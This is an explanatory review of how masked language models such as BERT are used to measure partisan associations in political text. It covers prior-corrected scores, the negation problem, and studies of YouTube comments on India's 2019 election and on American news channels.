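# Masked language models as probes of partisan association in political text

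## How does filling in a blank become a measurement of political association?

A masked language model predicts hidden words from the text on both sides of them. Political scientists and computer scientists use these models to study how newspapers, parties or online commenters write about people and issues. Usually a researcher takes a released model such as BERT, continues its training on text from one source, perhaps a single newspaper, and then gives it a sentence with a gap, such as "The senator is [blank]." The model assigns each entry in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. If "corrupt" receives a higher probability after training on one newspaper than after training on another, the papers may write about senators differently. The difference in probability may also have several less interesting causes, and most of the arithmetic in this field is meant to remove their effects.

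A probe is a sentence with a blank, and a template is its fixed wording. The target is the person, party or group under study. The attribute is the quality whose link to the target the researcher wants to measure. This link is called an association, and it is purely statistical.

### Training on hidden words

BERT came out of Google in 2018 and became the starting point for most of the studies in this field. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on about 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. Their software selects 15% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in each stretch of text at random, and the model has to predict the original token at each of those positions. The software replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a mask symbol, replaces 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues included these exceptions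 to reduce the mismatch between training and later use, because the mask symbol never appears when people adapt the model to ordinary tasks.

Generative models of the GPT family predict each word only from the words before it, while BERT uses the words on both sides. In "The senator was [blank] after the bribery trial", a masked model like BERT can use the last four words, which strongly affect what belongs in the blank.

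At each hidden position the network computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, which has 30,000 entries. A function called softmax then converts these numbers into probabilities:

P(w | context) = exp z(w) / Σ exp z(v), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

The probabilities add up to 1, so one word's probability can rise only if others fall. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of each token the software hid. Over millions of adjustments, the error is lowest when the probabilities match how often each word fills that kind of gap in the training text, which is why a prediction can serve as evidence about that text. The predictions are not simple counts, because the network generalises across similar sentences. What a newspaper writes about congressmen and governors also shapes its model's predictions about senators.

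An early political study shows how much further training can change these predictions. In *Mining Insights from Large-Scale Corpora Using Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Palakodety, KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell (2020) continued BERT's training on about 1.9 million English YouTube comments from the 100 days before the results of India's 2019 general election. The original model completed "[blank] Gandhi" with Indira, the late prime minister, at a probability of 0.82. After the training, the top completion was Rahul, the Congress party's candidate for prime minister, at 0.60. For "Narendra [blank]", the original model predicted Kumar at 0.16, and Modi was not among its top three completions. The further training raised Modi to 0.70. Palakodety and colleagues treated this as a sanity check, which is fair, since a famous name is much easier to recover than an opinion.

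### Why names and rare adjectives cause trouble

BERT's list of 30,000 tokens cannot hold every English word or every politician's name, so it splits rare words into word pieces, using a method that *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes. An algorithm searches for a set of pieces, fixed in size, that can spell out a large body of text using as few pieces as possible, so common words stay whole while unusual ones are split. In the paper's example sentence, "makers" and "orders" stay intact, while "feud" becomes "fe" plus "ud" and "Jet" becomes "J" plus "et".

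Each gap holds one token, which may be only a piece of a word. To predict a word of three tokens, a researcher has to supply three gaps and decide whether the model fills them all at once or one after another. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a model fills three neighbouring gaps independently in a sentence about Barack Obama's profession and produces "United of president". The researcher also doesn't know in advance how many tokens the right answer has. Adding up the tokens' log-probabilities tends to favour short answers, dividing by length corrects for this only roughly, and each choice can change the ranking of the candidates. These problems are common, since more than 75% of the facts in the database that Jiang and colleagues drew on involve names or terms of several tokens.

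Many researchers leave such words out, which can change the results. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, used a standard list of first names from psychology and found only five of its African American names in BERT's vocabulary. When they reran an established test on an older kind of word representation with the shortened list, a known association between names and pleasantness was no longer statistically significant, which they attributed to the missing names. Palakodety and colleagues instead added words to the vocabulary. About 75% of the terms that occurred at least five times in their comments were absent from it, so they added the 900 most frequent tokens of their corpus before training. This helps with prediction, but BERT has no earlier training on the added tokens, so scores that compare their probability before and after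 further training are meaningless.

The difficulty applies only to the word being predicted. A politician's name can be split into four tokens without much harm if it is in the visible part of the sentence, because the model reads all four together. This is a good practical reason to put the name in the template and predict an adjective. The same difficulty also pushes researchers towards blunt adjectives, since "good" and "bad" are single tokens and many more precise words are not.

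### From a readability test to a political probe

Wilson Taylor introduced the fill-in-the-blank exercise in 1953, in *Journalism Quarterly*, as a way to measure how readable a passage is. Taylor deleted words, asked people to restore them, and took a high rate of success as a sign of an easy text. Matuschak points out, in notes on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure", that the deletions had to be random, unlike those in a school exam, where the teacher picks the word to remove. Language teachers later used the exercise to grade the reader instead of the passage. The score can therefore measure either the text or whoever fills in the blanks, and this ambiguity remains when the method is used in machine learning. Devlin and colleagues name Taylor's test as the inspiration for BERT's training.

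A year after BERT appeared, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) turned BERT's training exercise, filling in blanks, into a way to measure how many facts a released model had absorbed. It converted database entries into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in [blank]", and counted how often the model ranked the correct word first among some 21,000 candidates. On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, the larger version of BERT did so 32.3% of the time. A purpose-built system that extracted facts from relevant sentences, with generous help in matching names, reached 33.8%, and always guessing the most frequent answer for each relation scored 22.0%. BERT did better where each subject has exactly one answer, as with capital cities (74.5%), than where many subjects share many answers (24.3%).

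Petroni and colleagues cautioned that a model might fill in a blank correctly only because two names often occur together. They wrote one template per relation by hand, knowing that other wordings would give better or worse results. They therefore argued that their figures were a lower bound, because a model contains a fact if any phrasing draws it out. They allowed only one-token answers, since the settings needed for longer ones would have obscured what they were trying to measure. The spelling of an answer could still decide the result. For the party of Gordon Scholes, an Australian politician, BERT ranked "Labour" first and "Labor", the spelling the party uses, fifth.

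Much the same procedure can measure associations, but "The senator is [blank]" has no right answer, unlike "Dante was born in [blank]." A probability can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with another. The argument that a prompt sets a lower bound on what the model has learned also fails, because if one wording links a senator with honesty and another links the same senator with corruption, neither is the better measure. Kurita and colleagues applied the probe to gender and race in 2019, and Palakodety and colleagues applied it to an election in 2020. Later studies differ largely in the comparison they choose.

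### The main scores

The simplest score is the raw probability of the attribute in a sentence that contains the target:

P(attribute | sentence with target)

The probability a model assigns to a word in a blank is easy to misread, because common words receive high probabilities almost everywhere and grammar often determines the answer regardless of politics. In *Capturing Topic Framing via Masked Language Modeling*, Guo, Ma and Vosoughi (2023) trained separate models on ten American news outlets. When the word before "affordable care act" was masked in a sentence, every model predicted "the" with a probability above 0.99, so a blank like this provides no information about slant.

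A common remedy is to take two opposed words and compare them in the same gap:

log P(good | sentence) − log P(bad | sentence)

A positive value means that "good" is the likelier completion, and zero means that the two are equally likely. Anything that changes both probabilities by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. But the score doesn't show how likely either word was. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 give the same score as 0.0004 and 0.0002, although both words are unlikely completions in the second case. For this reason, *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022), which compares "he" with "she" before a list of professions, also reports the sum of the two probabilities to check whether the sentence is natural. Political studies could do the same, since they already compute both probabilities.

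The opposed words may themselves differ in frequency. In most sentences "he" is likelier than "she" whatever the profession, so a plain ratio would make nearly every job look male. Kurita and colleagues correct for this in four steps. They write a template, for instance "[target] is a [attribute]". They hide the target and record its probability with the attribute visible, as in "[blank] is a programmer". They then hide the attribute too and record the target's probability again, in "[blank] is a [blank]". The association is the logarithm of the first figure over the second:

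association = log ( P(target | attribute visible) / P(target | attribute hidden) )

The denominator is the prior, the probability that the sentence frame alone gives to the target. A value above zero means that the attribute makes the target more likely than the frame alone does. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) explains that correcting for the prior is meant to attribute the remaining difference to the attribute rather than to a general tendency to predict one gender. To compare two targets, Kurita and colleagues subtract one association from the other. The result is the log-ratio of "he" to "she" with the profession visible, minus the same log-ratio with the profession hidden.

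The prior-corrected score found significant associations in all five categories that Kurita and colleagues tested, while an older method that compares the geometry of word representations found none in BERT. The score remains in use, and *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of gender in BERT, presents it among the established approaches. But it has limits that matter for politics. The prior itself depends on a template, a sentence with two gaps, and small rewordings can change the final score a great deal. The score also doesn't measure whether an association is flattering. Kurita and colleagues found that 80.0% of positive traits were more strongly associated with male pronouns, but so were 78.9% of negative traits.

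Kurita and colleagues put the target in the gap, whereas political probes often show the target and hide the attribute. Reversing the formula to match gives log P(attribute | target visible) − log P(attribute | target hidden). By Bayes' rule, the two versions would be equal if all the probabilities came from a single consistent distribution. Masked training does not enforce that consistency, so reversing the template may change the score.

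When the interest lies in a particular body of text, the natural comparison is with the model before it met that text:

P(attribute | sentence, further-trained model) / P(attribute | sentence, base model)

Here the base model is the model as released, and Guo and colleagues call this general normalisation. They also tried taking the denominator from a model trained on the articles of all ten outlets together. This removes what the outlets share, such as subject matter and news style, and leaves what is specific to each. Each method brought their results much closer to human judgements of the outlets.

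Dividing by the base probability matters when a study compares different words or combines many words into a profile of each source. Guo and colleagues, for example, represent each outlet by a list of word probabilities and measure the angle between lists. Without normalisation, a handful of words that are likely in any English text would dominate that angle. The division makes no difference when a researcher compares two models with the same base on one word in one sentence, because the base probability cancels and the normalised scores rank the models as the raw ones do.

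Some probes score whole sentences instead of single words. A left-to-right model can multiply the probability of each word given the words before it, but a masked model has no such chain. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, use a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. They hide each token in turn, record the log-probability of the true token given all the others, and add up the results:

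PLL(sentence) = Σ log P(token t | all other tokens in the sentence)

A researcher could score "The senator is honest" against "The senator is corrupt" in this way, or swap one party's name for another's and keep the rest. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, show that the method inflates the scores of words that the model splits into pieces. BERT breaks "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and each piece is easy to predict when the other two are visible, even if the whole word is unexpected in its sentence. In the same way, an obscure politician whose name splits into several pieces can look more expected than a well-known one with a short name. To correct this, Kauf and Ivanova hide each piece together with all later pieces of the same word. The gain was small on a benchmark of grammatical sentence pairs (84.2 to 84.7 for the base version of BERT),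 but those pairs are more tightly matched than most pairs of politicians' names, so the correction may matter more for names.

### An invented example

Suppose that two models, A and B, start from the same base model and then train on different newspapers. All numbers here are invented. Given "The senator is [blank]", model A assigns "corrupt" a probability of 0.06 and "honest" 0.03. Model B assigns them 0.04 and 0.02. The base model assigns "corrupt" 0.02. When the target is also hidden, so that the sentence reads "The [blank] is [blank]", model A assigns "corrupt" a probability of 0.05 in the final blank and model B assigns it 0.01. With natural logarithms, the scores are as follows.

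| Score for "corrupt" | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.06 | 0.04 | A |
| Log-ratio of "corrupt" to "honest" | 0.69 | 0.69 | equal |
| Ratio to the base model | 3.0 | 2.0 | A |
| Log-ratio to the same model with the target hidden | 0.18 | 1.39 | B |

In this invented case, Newspaper A writes "corrupt" about nearly everybody, and only slightly more often about senators than about others. Newspaper B uses the word sparingly and reserves it for senators. The raw figures show which paper more often presents senators as corrupt, while the last row shows which paper singles them out. If a study reports one of these scores but draws the conclusion that the other would support, collecting more data will not correct the error.

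### Describing a text or describing a model

The choice of score depends on what the probe is meant to describe. Guo and colleagues use the probe to describe news coverage, with the model only as an instrument. Petroni and colleagues use it to describe released models, and state that they did not study how well such models capture a given body of text. Kurita and colleagues were also concerned with BERT itself, and with the harm it might do in a system that filters job applications.

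Confusing these aims can lead to two opposite errors. A researcher who trains BERT on one party's speeches and finds a hostile completion may blame the party for an association that BERT had already learned from Wikipedia. Conversely, a researcher who has just trained BERT on angry comments may take a hostile completion as evidence that BERT itself is prejudiced.

Normalisation makes sense if the score is meant to describe the text, because it removes the base model's prior tendencies, but those tendencies are part of the finding if the score is meant to describe the model. If a recruiting tool favours "he" in every sentence, all of that bias affects applicants, and a score that removes the prior omits part of it.

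The two aims also need different outside evidence. A claim about a newspaper should agree with what people find when they read it, so Guo and colleagues checked their results against human judgements of the outlets. Claims about a model should instead be checked against its behaviour in use, which Kurita and colleagues did with a system that decides whom a pronoun refers to. The system left female pronouns without a referent more readily when a passage's topics leaned more strongly male by their score, but the correlation was weak, at 0.207.

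### Masked models in 2025 and 2026

BERT and its close relative RoBERTa are still common in research, but there are newer masked models. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens and accepts passages of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT. It comes in versions with 149 million and 395 million parameters and has a French counterpart, ModernCamemBERT. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) uses both models as a base for further training. Political scientists also have specialised models such as ConfliBERT, which was trained on text about armed conflict. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) compared ConfliBERT with a ModernBERT adapted to sort terrorist attacks by type. ConfliBERT scored 79.3% and ModernBERT 75.5%, with most of the gap in rare kinds of attack.

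These models are tiny compared with the generative models that now dominate the field, which is partly why analysts still use them. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) credits them with steadier predictions and lower computing costs on tasks with fixed labels. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) emphasize that a BERT-type model always returns the same output for the same input if the random seed and software are held fixed, whereas the output of generative models varies from run to run and a company may alter or withdraw a commercial model. These differences are smaller for generative models that researchers run on their own machines. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) covers 34 political science tasks and finds that such models are often close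 to commercial ones in performance and that their versions are easier to preserve.

All of this evidence comes from classification, where a model sorts texts into categories, and it does not establish that masked-word probes work. Masked models are still useful for probing because they give a probability for a gap anywhere in a sentence and are small enough for a researcher to train a separate copy for each newspaper or party. Repeatability does not ensure accuracy, since, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note, a perfectly stable measure can be wrong in the same way every time. The newer base models also make it harder to tell which associations came from the newspaper under study, because their original training text already contained so much political writing. Meher observes that 2 trillion tokens of varied text inevitably include a great deal of news reporting and policy discussion. The original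 BERT had the same problem to a lesser degree.

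## Can a model trained on viewers' comments stand in for an opinion poll?

Opinion polls are slow and expensive, and Indian law bans the release of polling figures close to an election. YouTube comments arrive every day, and a model trained on them will complete almost any sentence about a candidate or an issue. In their study of India's 2019 election, Palakodety and colleagues proposed such models as a cheap, fast complement to surveys. The predictions followed what commenters were discussing, sometimes closely, but it is much less certain that they measured what the public wanted.

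### India's 2019 election

Palakodety and colleagues gathered 6,182,868 comments by about 1.5 million users on 38 YouTube news channels. Fourteen of the channels were national, and the rest served the 12 states with at least 20 seats each in the lower house of parliament. Of the 1.9 million English comments they kept for training, 78% came from the national channels. They trained one BERT model on all of these comments and another on those from the national channels alone. They also trained a separate model on each week's comments to plot the predictions over time.

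They compared the two candidates for prime minister, Narendra Modi and Rahul Gandhi, using the sentences "Vote for [blank]" and "[blank] will win". The table gives the probabilities from models trained on comments from the whole period, and the ratios calculated from them.

| Sentence | Comments removed before training | "Modi" | "Rahul" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for [blank] | none | 0.2345 | 0.0065 | 36 to 1 |
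| Vote for [blank] | those containing "vote for Modi" | 0.1025 | 0.0042 | 24 to 1 |
| [blank] will win | none | 0.2549 | 0.0219 | 12 to 1 |
| [blank] will win | those containing "Modi will win" | 0.1721 | 0.0122 | 14 to 1 |

The deletions tested whether BERT was only counting phrases. The team reasoned that if it was, removing every comment with the words "vote for Modi" should put Rahul ahead. Modi stayed far ahead, so the prediction does not depend on that exact phrase. But the remaining comments still included "vote for Narendra Modi" and every other mention of him. Modi was the sitting prime minister, and BERT is likely to predict a frequently mentioned name wherever a name fits. Testing a sentence such as "[blank] will lose" would have helped to separate prominence from support. If Modi led there too, much of his lead in the table would come from how often people wrote his name. The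 study did not include such a test or correct for how likely BERT was to predict each name regardless of the sentence.

The best argument for using a model is that it can handle rare wordings. "Vote for" occurs 26,301 times in the comments, but "cast your vote to" occurs only 22 times, too few for a simple count of the names that follow. A model can still give a usable probability for the rarer phrase by generalising from similar sentences. For the two sentences in the table, however, counting works well enough, and the team's word clouds of neighbouring words also showed Modi and his party, the BJP, far ahead.

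### Comparing the predictions with polls

Most exit polls predicted a BJP victory, though their seat counts varied widely, and the party won an outright majority. The weekly models also put the BJP ahead of its main rival, Congress. This agreement is weak evidence that such models can stand in for a poll, because it covers only the winner of one election, and anyone who expected the incumbent to win would also have been right.

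The size of the lead is harder to reconcile with surveys. Palakodety and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of Indians viewed Modi favourably, and describe support for Rahul Gandhi as very low. In the same survey, by Pew Research Center (2017), 58% viewed Gandhi favourably, while 84% viewed the BJP favourably and 59% viewed Congress favourably. These figures should not match the model's exactly, since a respondent can like both politicians but vote for only one. According to Pew Research Center's *Three Years In, Modi Remains Very Popular*, 60% of Congress supporters had a favourable view of the BJP. Still, a reader could not tell from a ratio of 36 to 1 that a majority of the country liked Gandhi. Palakodety and colleagues point out that he lost a family stronghold in the election and then resigned as party leader, but those events are weak evidence of how many people supported him.

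Unlike a poll question about which party will win, the prompt "[blank] will win" accepts any word that fits, so a party's probability can fall even if its support hasn't. In the weekly charts, the probabilities of both parties fell sharply in the third week, around the end of February, though nothing suggests that both had lost support at once. India and Pakistan were close to war, and commenters were arguing about which country would win it, so "India" and "Pakistan" drew probability away from the parties.

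Palakodety and colleagues plotted the raw probabilities for the two parties, so their charts mix changes in party support with changes of subject. Plotting the log-ratio of the two probabilities would remove the dip if both had fallen by the same factor.

### The country's biggest problem

To track national priorities, the team trained one model per month and had each fill in the blank in "The biggest problem of India is [blank]". With all the English comments, terrorism ranked first in February (0.28), the month of a deadly attack at Pulwama in Kashmir. Corruption ranked first from March to May, and unemployment ranked second in April and May (0.21 in both months).

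Palakodety and colleagues compared these lists with a mid-2018 survey of 2,521 people, described in Pew Research Center's *A Sampling of Public Opinion in India*. In that survey, 76% called a lack of jobs a very big problem, 73% rising prices, 66% corrupt officials and 65% terrorism. Three of those four appear in the model's lists, which the team took as a sign that the method could be an alternative to traditional surveys. Rising prices, second in the survey, are not among the top three completions in any month, although a single word such as "inflation" would fit the blank. The team attribute the discrepancies to the Pulwama attack and the crisis that followed, which came after the survey. That could explain why terrorism rose in the lists, but it is a less convincing explanation for the absence of prices. The two methods also measure different things, since Pew's respondents could call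 every problem very big, whereas a higher probability for one completion leaves less for the others.

The monthly figures may also be unstable. In March the model for the national channels ranked unemployment first at 0.14, with corruption at 0.09. Adding the regional channels, which supplied about a fifth of the English comments over the whole period, raised corruption to 0.47. Regional commenters may have been preoccupied with corruption that month, or models trained on a single month may vary widely between training runs. Repeating the training with different random seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

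A local question gave a more promising result. The models trained on all comments and on the national channels completed a sentence about the biggest problem of Chennai, a city in Tamil Nadu, with corruption, terrorism and unemployment. A model trained only on comments from Tamil channels completed it with the water crisis, before the city's shortage drew worldwide attention in June 2019. A national survey with a fixed list of problems could easily miss this, so the method seems better suited to suggesting survey questions than to replacing respondents' answers.

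### Hostile completions about religious groups

Palakodety and colleagues also used the prompts "Hindus are [blank]" and "Muslims are [blank]". BERT as released completed both mostly with neutral words. After they trained it on all the English comments, its most likely completion was "fools" for both groups (probability 0.13 for Hindus, 0.09 for Muslims), followed by "terrorists" (0.05 and 0.06). They interpreted the near-identical lists of completions as a hint that Indian politics was polarised along religious lines.

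If BERT links the two religions, hostility towards one might spill over to the other. To test this, the researchers removed the comments that contained common terms for one religion, retrained the model and prompted it about the other. The same two words still ranked highest. This makes spillover less likely, but BERT had already been trained on text about both religions, and most of what it learned in that original training survives further training.

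The study doesn't test the same sentence with an unrelated group, such as "Farmers are [blank]" or "Journalists are [blank]". If "fools" were also the top completion for farmers, the completions would reflect how people argue under news videos, whatever the topic. This is quite possible, because comments of the form "X are ..." often judge X, and online the judgement is often an insult. A general habit of insult would also explain why the two lists look alike, without any polarisation between Hindus and Muslims. Without this comparison, the probe shows only that training on these comments made the completions hostile, not that the hostility is related to religion.

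Other evidence in the study has a baseline. Slurs appeared in 7.22% of the four-word contexts around religious terms, compared with 4.39% of four-word stretches from other comments. A word-list method classed 18.55% of comments with religious terms as negative, compared with 4.13% of the rest, but it also classed more of them as positive (33.64% compared with 18.47%). Comments about religion may be longer, and longer comments reach either threshold more easily because the method adds up the scores of all the words in a comment. The slur count is therefore the better evidence that religion attracted hostility, and it can be made without a masked model.

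### Six American news channels

In *Fringe News Networks*, KhudaBukhsh, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) applied the method to American cable news. They studied the YouTube channels of CNN, MSNBC and Fox News and of three smaller conservative networks, OANN, Newsmax and Blaze TV. For each network, they trained a BERT model on the comments under videos posted between the US presidential election on 3 November 2020 and 5 January 2021, the day before the attack on the US Capitol. They then gave each model the sentence "The biggest problem of America is [blank]" to complete.

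| Channel | Three likeliest completions |
|---|---|
| MSNBC | Trump, covid, unemployment |
| CNN | corruption, racism, Trump |
| Fox News | socialism, corruption, communism |
| OANN | communism, corruption, socialism |
| Newsmax | communism, corruption, socialism |
| Blaze TV | corruption, poverty, socialism |

"Socialism" appears for all four conservative channels and neither of the other two, as most observers of American politics would expect. "Corruption" appears for five of the six, but readers cannot tell from the completion whose corruption the commenters meant.

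To measure views of the election result, the team compared the probability of "won" in two sentences, "Trump has [blank] the 2020 election" and "Biden has [blank] the 2020 election":

score for Trump = P(won | Trump sentence) / ( P(won | Trump sentence) + P(won | Biden sentence) )

The score for Biden has Biden's probability in the numerator, so the two scores add up to 1. Because the formula compares the candidates only with each other, it avoids the problem that produced the dip in the Indian charts. The channels, from the lowest Trump score to the highest, were MSNBC, CNN, Fox News, OANN, Blaze TV and Newsmax. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues concluded that commenters on the smaller networks had more doubts about the legitimacy of the result. They published the order without the scores, so readers cannot tell whether Newsmax scored 0.51 or 0.95, or whether the gaps between neighbouring channels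 were larger than chance differences between training runs.

They checked the order with an inference model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another. They measured what fraction of 5,000 comments from each channel implied "I prefer Trump as my president". This gave the same order, except that Blaze TV and Newsmax changed places. They then did the same with "I prefer Biden as my president". If both sentences measured a single scale from Biden to Trump, the Biden order should be the reverse of the Trump order. From the lowest fraction to the highest, the Biden order was Blaze TV, OANN, Fox News, Newsmax, MSNBC and CNN, so Newsmax comments implied a preference for Biden more often than Fox comments did.

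The six channels form 15 pairs. The ranking from the Trump sentence differs from the masked-model ranking on one pair, and the ranking from the Biden sentence, once reversed, differs on four. All three rankings separate MSNBC and CNN from the conservative channels, and that division is reasonably secure. The order among the conservative channels is not secure, and the claim that the smaller networks differed from Fox depends on that order. The check also changes the question, because a commenter can prefer Trump and still accept that Biden won.

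### Why "not" causes trouble

Both studies had to deal with a known weakness of masked models, which is that "not" can make little difference to their predictions. The comment "Muslims are not terrorists" defends Muslims, but when training hides its last word, BERT learns to predict "terrorists" from the remaining words. If "not" has little effect, this training also raises the probability of "terrorists" in "Muslims are [blank]", so a comment defending the group adds to the hostile score.

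Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found that adding "not" to a sentence can leave BERT's prediction unchanged. They inserted negations into the factual sentences that Petroni and colleagues had used. For "Birds cannot [blank]", the larger BERT still ranked "fly" first, with a slightly higher probability than for "Birds can [blank]". On their largest set of facts, the smaller BERT's top completion stayed the same in 52.1% of cases. Kassner and Schütze suspect that negated sentences are too rare in the training text, so the sentence most similar to a negated one is usually affirmative. They also trained a BERT from scratch on artificial statements, half of them negated. Its accuracy was 0.9 on statements it had seen but only 0.2 on new ones. After training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified new ones perfectly. BERT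 can therefore learn what "not" does, but it learns this poorly by filling in blanks.

Factual sentences make a harsh test because the link between birds and flying is so strong. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) avoided this in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* by putting the relevant information in the text itself, as in "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to [blank]." They kept only the cases in which a model filled the blank with the verb from the first sentence, then negated one of the two sentences so that repeating the verb no longer made sense. The smaller BERT, the size that Palakodety and colleagues used, stopped repeating the verb in only 3.6% of cases when the second sentence was negative and 1.2% when the first was. Adding the harmless word "very" changed its completion in 25.5% of cases. The choice of base model matters a good deal here, since the larger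 version of RoBERTa did much better, at 64.7% and 82.8%, and was the only one of four models to follow the expected pattern.

Newer generative models have a related problem. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The models preferred the right answer in 92% to 97% of affirmative sentences but in only 45% to 58% of negated ones. Yet in at least 95% of pairs, adding the negation moved the preference in the right direction. The models had processed the "not", but later layers promoted words that commonly go with the subject, and the models often preferred those words instead. Switching off some of those later components raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64% and 69%.

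To test whether negation had produced their result, Palakodety and colleagues deleted every comment that contained a word from a list of negations, which removed about 20% of the corpus, and retrained the models. The order of the completions about Hindus and Muslims did not change, so they concluded that negation was not responsible. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues followed the same procedure for the American channels.

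The published list contains "not" and contractions such as "don't" and "isn't", but lacks "never", "aren't", "hasn't" and "didn't". "Muslims aren't terrorists" would therefore stay in the Indian corpus, and "Trump hasn't won" would stay in the American one if that study used the same list. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) uses 214 ways of expressing negation, including "no longer", "forbid" and "unable", and a short list will miss most of them.

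A longer list of negation words would worsen the other problem with deletion, which is that it discards real opinions. "Trump has not won" directly addresses the question behind the American probe, yet the procedure removes it. Suppose that on one channel 300 people write "Trump has won" and 700 write "Trump has not won", while on another 300 write "Trump has won" and nobody denies it. After deletion both channels contain 300 assertions and no denials, so a model's scores would not distinguish the divided audience from the unanimous one. The loss affects both camps, because people who believed that the election was stolen often said so by denying that Biden had won. The procedure also removes whole comments, so "Trump has won and they can't hide it" disappears because of "can't". Deletion prevents the model from counting denials as assertions, but it also leaves the denials out of the score.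 Before deleting anything, researchers could at least count the affirmative and negated versions of each probe sentence in every corpus, which would show how much the score omits.

Extra training on negation is an alternative to deletion. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) trained BERT to judge whether a sentence still follows from the one before it after someone adds or removes a "not". On one set of negated facts, the share of cases in which the smaller BERT still gave the original answer fell from 22.31% to 2.35%, though they warn that a model could score zero on this test by answering at random. The gains were modest on a harder test, in which models answer questions about passages containing negation. With all of Tan and Blanco's types of negation, the larger BERT improved from 46.8% to 48.6%. It is an open question whether these gains would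 survive further training on political comments.

### Mention and endorsement

Even a model that handled "not" perfectly would learn from quotations, questions and sarcasm. "Has Trump won the 2020 election?" and "They actually believe Trump has won" both train it to predict "won" near "Trump". Masked training rewards the model for predicting the hidden word, whether the commenter believes the sentence or is mocking it.

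In the American study, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues ranked three-word phrases by frequency in equal amounts of text from each channel. They assumed that people who wrote "stop the steal", the slogan of the protests against the result, very likely believed that the election was fraudulent. As they expected, the slogan ranked high on Newsmax (63rd) and OANN (75th). But it also ranked higher on CNN (111th) and MSNBC (123rd) than on Fox News (134th). If using the slogan meant believing it, MSNBC's commenters would have doubted the result more than Fox's, which contradicts the order from the masked models. More likely, some of them were attacking the slogan, or Trump supporters had come to argue under videos from hostile channels.

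The most direct remedy is to read a sample. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues did this for the networks' own broadcasts. They treated "President-elect Biden" in a video transcript as a sign that the network accepted the election result, and read 100 uses to confirm that speakers were not rejecting the title. Reading a similar sample of comments that mention Trump and winning, and sorting them into assertions, denials and quotations, would show how often a mention is an endorsement on each channel. That proportion probably differs between channels, which would distort the comparison between them. The inference model partly addresses this because it classifies comments by what they imply, but it also makes errors, and the study does not report its accuracy on political comments.

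### Commenters and voters

Even if every comment were sincere and the model understood them all, the scores would describe the people who comment, who may not represent the electorate. The Indian study used only comments in English, less than a third of the total. Pew Research Center's 2017 survey found that Congress was more popular in the countryside (63%) than in cities (51%). People with little schooling were also more likely to support it than those with some college education. Indians who discuss politics in English on YouTube are probably more urban and better educated than average, so their comments would understate support for Congress. Some commenters may not have been Indian voters, since many were discussing a Pakistani victory in the third week.

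Collecting more comments would not make the sample representative. Pew's 2,521 respondents can represent a country because of how pollsters select them, but 1.5 million users who chose to comment may not. Palakodety and colleagues repeated their analyses with one randomly chosen comment per user and got similar results. That check addresses people who post constantly, but not people who run several accounts, as the team acknowledges, or the much larger number who never post.

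Another problem with the American channels is that their audiences were shifting. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues followed 69,766 users who commented on both Fox News and Newsmax. Of these users' comments on the two channels, 9% were on Newsmax before the election and 43% after it. Over the same period, the average share of dislikes among viewers' ratings of Fox videos rose from 18% to 28%. A model trained on Fox comments from those weeks therefore reflects a mixture of loyal viewers, viewers who were leaving and people who had come to complain, so its predictions can't easily be treated as the opinion of Fox viewers.

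In a later study, *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) used news instead of comments, training a separate BERT model on a week of coronavirus coverage from each of four outlets (CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and National Public Radio). They turned questions from 2020 Pew surveys into sentences with a blank and scored each possible answer. The score was the trained model's total probability for the answer and its synonyms, divided by the base model's probability for the answer. Respondents had named their main source of news, so the researchers could compare each model's scores with the share of that outlet's audience who chose each answer.

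The scores had a moderate correlation of 0.458 with the survey shares. Without the synonyms it fell to 0.190, so the result depends heavily on this technical choice. The released BERT, with no news training, reached 0.274. Because its predictions are the same for every outlet, that correlation can reflect only how popular the answers were in general, which may also explain part of the 0.458. When Chu and colleagues used the scores to predict the survey shares, the error was 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas pollsters usually worry about errors of a few percentage points.

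On a second set of questions, about consumer confidence, the overall correlation was only 0.104. It reached 0.376 for questions about how the country or the wider economy had been doing. For questions about respondents' own recent past it was negative, with a 95% interval from −0.380 to −0.141. Chu and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that people learn about the national economy from the news but know their own finances firsthand. They say such models cannot replace surveys, and suggest using them to estimate how opinion changes between surveys.

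## Can fill-in-the-blank predictions rank news outlets by slant?

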